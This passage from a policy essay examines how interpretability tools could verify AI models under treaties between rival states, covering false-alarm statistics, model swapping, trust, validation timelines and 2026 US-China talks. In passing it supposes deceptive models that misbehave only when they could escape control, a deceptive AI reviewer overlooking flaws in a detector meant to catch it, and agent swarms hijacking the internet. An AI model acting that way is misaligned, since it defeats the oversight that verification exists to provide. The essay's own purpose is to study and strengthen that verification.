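If *b* is the share of models with a fault, the chance that a flagged model is faulty is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the example with 40 models, *d* is 90%, *f* is 5% and *b* is 5%, so a flag raises the chance of a fault from 5% to 49%. A clean result lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.6%.

O'Neill argues that a decision to accuse should also depend on what each outcome is worth. If *B* is the benefit of acting against a faulty model and *C* is the harm from acting against a sound one, acting makes sense when the chance of a fault is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). If inspectors only want to ask the developer some questions, *C* might be a ninth of *B*, and any chance above 10% is enough. If they want to suspend the model, and *B* and *C* are equal, the chance must be above 50%. For a government that would lose nine times as much by leaving the agreement wrongly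 as it would gain by leaving rightly, it must be above 90%.

In the example, a single flag is enough to justify questions, not quite enough to justify a suspension, and far from enough to justify withdrawal. If a second, independent method with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance of a fault would rise to 94%.

O'Neill shows that a better verification system can leave more ambiguity in the evidence, because states are less likely to cheat when they expect inspectors to catch them. During the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration wanted systems that left as little ambiguity as possible.

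Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and then sees suspicious evidence that is 16 times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it isn't. It should now put the chance at 80%. A better verification system might discourage cheating, so that the government starts from only 2%. Even if the suspicious evidence were now 50 times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it isn't, the chance would rise only to about 50%. The government would be safer under the better system, even though it would be less sure what the evidence meant.

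This effect doesn't apply to hidden faults in the same way. Giving inspectors a better tool doesn't make a model less likely to have an accidental fault, so a flag from that tool should be more convincing.

### Inspecting the right model without stealing it

These calculations are useless if the state shows inspectors one model and uses another. The IAEA lists similar tricks for concealing the diversion of nuclear material, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site during an inspection. Scher and Thiergart list swapping models among the main difficulties in checking another country's models, along with keeping the process secure for both sides and having tests that work.

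Inspectors could identify a model by its hash, a short code calculated from its weights. Two models with the same hash almost certainly have identical weights. But a hash doesn't prove which model a data centre is running. Inspectors would also need chips or other equipment that could confirm this, and they would have to know about every copy of the model. One approach that Scher and Thiergart consider promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely.

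A matching hash isn't enough to establish how a model will behave, because its behaviour also depends on its instructions and the tools it can use. Any further training changes the weights, so it requires another inspection. If developers updated each of the 40 models every month, inspectors would have 480 versions a year to examine. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 5% of versions faulty, they would have to investigate about 23 false alarms, compared with about 2 if they inspected each model only once, although repeated alarms about nearly identical versions might be quick to resolve.

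Interpretability requires access to the weights, or at least to the activations, and a state that obtained a rival's weights would have the model itself. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to show compliance makes a state less secure. They propose building a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could test a model without revealing its contents.

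A smaller version of this idea is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from everyone else. Both states would approve the code, the developer would supply the weights, and the inspectors would receive only the result. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a determined government.

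This arrangement suits a fixed probe that returns a score. It is less suited to an open-ended investigation, in which the investigator decides what to try next based on what they read inside the model. The approved code might also have to retrain the probe for each new model.

The information that leaves the protected environment could also expose secrets. A pass or fail result reveals very little. A 1,000-word report is far too short to contain the weights of a trillion-parameter model, but it could easily contain a secret training method or a detail of a military plan. An interpretability tool that describes activations in words might reveal such things by accident, and limiting its output to a score would make it much less useful.

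Physical access can sometimes replace technology. Inspectors could visit the developer and run their tools on its computers, but they would have to make sure that those computers weren't supplying activations from a different model. This is a familiar but difficult security problem, and solving it wouldn't show whether the tools can detect deception.

### Whether a rival would believe the result

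The objection raised in reply to Nanda, that evidence from inside a model may not convince other people, is stronger between rival states. A government would have to give up a valuable model because a tool had found a suspicious pattern in the model's activations, and the state that wanted that government to stop might have built the tool.

The rival could reasonably suspect a trick, because a false alarm that delays its best model helps its competitor, and an honest mistake looks the same from the outside as a deliberate one. O'Neill adds that people with different expectations can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. With the error rates in the example, a flag would raise one person's estimate of the chance that a model was faulty from 1% to 15%, and another's from 30% to 89%.

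The best answer is to find a situation in which the model acts on the suspected aim, so that the rival can repeat the experiment on its own computers. Nobody then has to trust the tool, because the investigators used it only to decide where to look. This won't work for a model that misbehaves only in circumstances that investigators can't imitate, such as a real opportunity to escape their control.

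States could also build trust in the tool before they need it. Each side could plant faults in some models, mix them with sound ones, and let the other side's inspectors look for the faults. A government would probably be more convinced by seeing the tool find faults its own scientists had hidden than by a published detection rate. The test would also reveal false alarms, because each side would know which of its models were sound. But states might hold back their best ways of hiding faults, and success on planted faults would be weaker evidence that the tool can find accidental ones.

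Another problem is that the rival will want to examine the tool's code before trusting it, but could then use the code to practise for the test. Harack and colleagues include transparent infrastructure with secret test content among their best practices for verification. For a probe, the states could publish the method and keep some of the test questions secret. They could exchange hashes of those questions before the test and reveal the questions afterwards, which would prove that nobody had changed them to get a particular result. They would then need new secret questions for the next test.

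### The possible uses, from least to most demanding

An agreement could give interpretability several roles, which differ greatly in how reliable it has to be. The table ranks them in rough order.

| Role | What the evidence must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt questions or further tests | Provide some leads that turn out to be right | Time lost on false alarms |
| Help explain an incident | Give an account that investigators can check against records | Access to the right weights and records |
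| Add to the risk that a cheating state faces | Help raise the total detection probability above *G* / (*G* + *P*) | Rehearsal against the tool |
| Suspend a model during an inquiry | Be right about half the time, if a wrongful suspension costs as much as a justified one saves | False alarms and the rival's distrust |
| Prove a violation | Convince governments that don't trust the accuser | Turning internal evidence into behaviour |
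| Certify that a model has no serious hidden fault | Miss very few faults, at a rate that outsiders can confirm | Lack of representative test cases |

The less demanding roles depend on someone checking the results. An agreement could give inspectors the right to ask for more access after a flag without treating the flag as proof. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can also define uncooperativeness, such as a developer refusing that access, as a violation. This would give inspectors something to act on that everyone could see.

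The middle of the ranking could change with the circumstances. Suspending a model for a week may matter little during testing but a great deal when hospitals or armed forces depend on it. Contributing to deterrence is easy if there are many whistleblowers and effective spies, but much harder if interpretability has to provide most of the chance of detection.

Certification comes last because nobody checks a clean result before relying on it. In the example with 40 models a year, inspectors who certified every model that passed would certify at least one faulty model in about 18% of years, and the chance of this happening at least once in ten years would be about 87%. A cautious agreement could make certificates expire after a few months, limit them to the kinds of fault that inspectors had tested for, and still require developers to watch certified models for signs of trouble.

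## By what date the evidence would be needed

To certify a rival's models, states would need much better evidence than interpretability provides today, and they would need it before those models could do great harm. People have forecast when such evidence and such models will arrive, but they define these events so differently that the dates are hard to compare.

### Two sets of forecasts

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* gives an estimate of 5 to 10 years for reliably understanding what happens inside models. It contrasts this with a 2025 forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues that AI with human-level general abilities could exist as early as 2027. On these timelines, policymakers would have to either deploy very powerful systems that nobody understands or slow deployment and fall behind.

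FAS's comparison makes the gap look more certain than it is. FAS attributes the estimate of 5 to 10 years to AI companies, but its source is Amodei's personal bet. FAS also compares his whole range with only the earliest date for human-level AI. The memo also reports that many company heads and independent researchers think AI could match or surpass people within the next decade. If that takes until the mid-2030s, a reliable scan that arrived in 2030 would be several years early.

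Some warnings from 2026 concern much nearer dates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July and worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote in September, so his window runs from March to September 2027. Days earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, researchers at Anthropic had claimed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

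Mowshowitz reports that in November Anthropic revised its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. In the new version, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This warning is weaker than a forecast, because companies use these filings to disclose risks, some of which never materialise.

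| Who and when | Event | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, April 2025 (company goal) | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | By 2027 | Open, with a few weeks or a year left |
| Amodei, April 2025 (personal bet) | A scan that diagnoses problems in even very advanced AI | April 2030 to April 2035 | Open |
| Nanda, May 2025 | Human researchers make interpretability truly reliable | Never, though he isn't very confident | Open; he excludes research by AI systems |
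| Lindsey, December 2026 | Anthropic's newer interpretability research helps safety work | Immediately, or by June 2028 at the latest | Just announced |
| Amodei, April 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | As soon as 2026 or 2027 | 2026 is nearly over, and he still writes of critical capabilities as ahead |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, cited by FAS | Human-level general abilities | As early as 2027 | Open |
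| Many company heads and researchers, about 2025, cited by FAS | AI matches or surpasses people | Within a decade | Open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Open; he calls it a worry |
| Anthropic researchers, September 2026, reported by Mint | AI could kill everyone | By the end of the decade | Open |
| Anthropic, November 2026, reported by Mowshowitz | AI dramatically accelerates the company's progress | Perhaps "imminently" | A warning that it may happen soon |

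Seven of the ten rows come from Anthropic, its chief executive or its staff, so the table contains fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

None of the interpretability forecasts is about evidence that states could rely on. The research group AI Impacts also left this out when it asked in a survey whether users will be able to know the true reasons for AI systems' choices by 2028. Someone could expect this for ordinary requests and still doubt that the same methods would work on a model that was hiding its aims. A more useful question for a state would be whether, by a given date, outsiders will have run a blind trial in which a method caught at least 99% of deceptive models and wrongly flagged at most 1% of sound ones. People could later check whose forecast was right.

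It is also unclear which capability would make an agreement urgent. A swarm that could hijack much of the internet would probably alarm governments long before anyone agreed that AI had reached human level, but some governments might want it as a weapon.

### Working backwards from the end of 2028

Suppose two states want an agreement based on interpretability evidence by the end of 2028, and that researchers need 18 months to validate a tool and diplomats need 12 months to negotiate. If the diplomats wait until the validation is finished, the tool had to exist by mid-2026, 30 months before the deadline. If they negotiate during the validation, the tool must exist by mid-2027, about six months from now.

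Governments might also wait for early results and then begin talks. If validation takes *v* months, negotiation takes *n*, and talks begin *k* months into the validation, the tool must exist

max(*v*, *k* + *n*)

months before the agreement. If governments want to see nine months of results first, this comes to 21 months, and the tool must exist by the end of March 2027.

The next table applies the same durations to other dates for the tool.

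| When a usable tool exists | Earliest agreement if talks run alongside validation | Earliest agreement if talks follow it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Mid-2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
| End of 2027 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2030 | October 2031 | October 2032 |
| April 2035 | October 2036 | October 2037 |

If Anthropic meets its 2027 goal only at the end of that year, the agreement will be at least six months late. Even that assumes a tool that can detect most problems would be good enough, which is doubtful if the agreement requires certification.

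Eighteen months, or about 78 weeks, may be too short for the validation. Proving a 99% detection rate takes about 299 independent cases, so researchers would have to invent, plant and check nearly four new kinds of deception every week. AuditBench, by comparison, contains 14 kinds in total. Proving a 95% rate takes only 59 cases, or fewer than one a week, which several well-funded teams could plausibly manage. Proving a 99.9% rate would take about 38 a week.

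The models would also change during the trial. GPT-5.6 had just become available when Mowshowitz wrote *AI #176 Part 2* in July 2026, and by early December he was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. At that pace, a tool that passed after 18 months would have been tested on models several versions old. Researchers could instead validate the procedure for building the tool, but that would be weaker evidence about the newest model.

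New START offers some precedent for negotiating in 12 months. The United States and Russia signed it in April 2010 after about a year of talks, but they had decades of earlier treaties to build on and they agreed on what a warhead was. The treaty then took ten months to come into force. If an AI treaty took as long, talks would have to begin by the end of February 2027 for it to be in force by the end of 2028. Governments could save some of that time with a less formal agreement that didn't need ratification.

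Inspectors must also be able to confirm that they are testing the model in use, and this may take longer than building the interpretability tool. Harack and colleagues estimated that data-centre verification would need five years' work, so it would be ready in mid-2030 at the earliest. Brundage and colleagues thought their strictest audits might be ready by late 2027. If Harack and colleagues are right, a deception detector finished in 2027 could not support an agreement in 2028, even if it worked perfectly.

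The schedule also leaves no time to validate another tool if the first fails its trial in late 2028. States could reduce the risk of missing the deadline by testing several tools at once. If three tools each have a 50% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87.5%.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some of the research, and they could make the tool available sooner. Nanda's forecast doesn't cover what they might achieve.

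AI agents will probably help most where they can check their results quickly. An agent trying to rebuild activations more accurately gets a score for every attempt, so it can try thousands of variations. An agent trying to detect real deception has no such score, because trustworthy labels are scarce. Agents could help by inventing many of the 299 test cases, though near-copies would count for less.

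AI systems might also check research done by people or by other AI systems. Mowshowitz reports that AI reviewers find more than half of the major errors in papers, while human reviewers find 27%, but he cautions that this doesn't show the AI reviews are more useful. A sceptical state would also worry that a deceptive model reviewing interpretability research might have a reason to overlook errors in a tool meant to catch it.

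Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. Some AI skills could help both with interpretability research and with building more capable AI. For example, Mowshowitz reports that Astra can directly and usefully edit the weights of language models. Researchers could use such edits to test an explanation of how a model works, and a company could use them to make the model more capable.

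A simple calculation shows why it matters that diplomacy doesn't speed up as well. Suppose that, at today's pace, a dangerous capability is *C* years away and a usable tool is *W* years away, and that validation and negotiation then take *F* years. If AI makes both kinds of research *s* times faster but doesn't shorten *F*, the agreement will be ready

(*C* − *W*) / *s* − *F*

years before the danger. A negative number means that it will be late.

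| Years to the danger (*C*) | Years to the tool (*W*) | No speed-up | Both twice as fast | Both five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Half a year early | 1 year late | 1.9 years late |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 years late | 4 years late | 3.1 years late |

Here *F* is 2.5 years, as in the example where talks follow validation. In the first row, the agreement would have been ready in time, but the speed-up makes it late. In the second, the speed-up shortens the delay, but no speed-up, however large, can reduce it to 2.5 years.

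It would help if AI sped up interpretability more than capabilities, but perhaps not enough. If interpretability research in the first row became three times as fast and capabilities research twice as fast, the agreement would still be half a year late. States could gain more by shortening *F*. If they negotiated during validation, *F* would fall to 1.5 years, and the agreement would be half a year early.

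### What a slowdown could buy

Amodei also wants to delay the point at which models reach critical levels of capability. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then barely capable of deception or cheating, and studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models give researchers far more to study, and according to Mint, he expects interpretability and testing to be among the areas that benefit from a slower pace.

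In the 2028 example with overlapping talks, one extra year would move the deadline for the tool from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and two would move it to mid-2029. Anthropic could then meet its goal at the end of 2027 and leave time for delays. A scan that arrived in April 2030, the earliest date in Amodei's bet, would require nearly three extra years, and one that arrived in April 2035 would require nearly eight.

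A slowdown would also need verification. Amodei proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, ongoing, employee-like access. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and mentions that bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. He is more cautious about coordinating with authoritarian governments because compliance is hard to verify, but he supports it as far as it is possible.

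Evaluators could provide useful evidence even if they can't read a model's internals. Someone inside a company can learn how large a training run is or whether staff skipped a test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published figures for how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time, and proposed them as a way to understand progress and help pace it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Inspectors could check compliance with a limit on how fast perplexity falls much more easily than they could check a model's honesty, though developers could still make a model more capable through later training.

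Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that AI companies aren't giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Rival governments would have more to hide than friendly companies do, and less reason to trust inspectors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation on the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. In the calculation above, such limits would slow capabilities research. They could also slow interpretability research unless the law let AI systems work freely on safety, but companies might then describe many other kinds of research as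 safety work.

Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz takes this as an objection to the United States pausing without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. His answer would matter a lot for an agreement between states, because his objection about authoritarian rivals would largely disappear if they paused too.

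Others want to change the dates as well as predict them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its scenario *AI 2027* with *Plan A*, which Mowshowitz describes as a positive vision of what its writers think people should do. He thinks people should take it seriously, though he doesn't endorse all of its recommendations or predictions.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal in Amodei's first essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". He also reports that President Xi of China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

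### The talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese presidents had already decided in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After they met again in Washington in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the name doesn't limit the talks to systems far more capable than people. China also announced a November round and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

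The incident channel is the most concrete part of the plan, but it needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Interpretability could help fairly soon, because the country under attack would want to know why the agent did it.

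Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This puts evidence about models on the agenda only in a weak sense. Each side would explain how it tests its own models, but would not have to let its rival test them or rely on the rival's results.

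Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Interpretability could do little to verify this promise, because whether an officer must approve an attack depends on military procedures as well as on the model.

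The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Getting from an agreement to hold talks to a promise without details had taken six months, so 12 months for a full agreement seems optimistic. But Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails as recently as September, so political obstacles can disappear quickly.

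Export controls make the timing harder to predict. On 16 November, days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Such controls may preserve an American lead that companies could use for safety research, but they also give the two governments another dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

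The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Talks lasting 12 months could begin as late as the end of 2027 for an agreement at the end of 2028, but the tool would have to exist by mid-2027. The two sides could use their exchange of testing practices to prepare to validate it. Without showing each other a model, they could agree on which behaviour counts as deception and how to run a blind trial.
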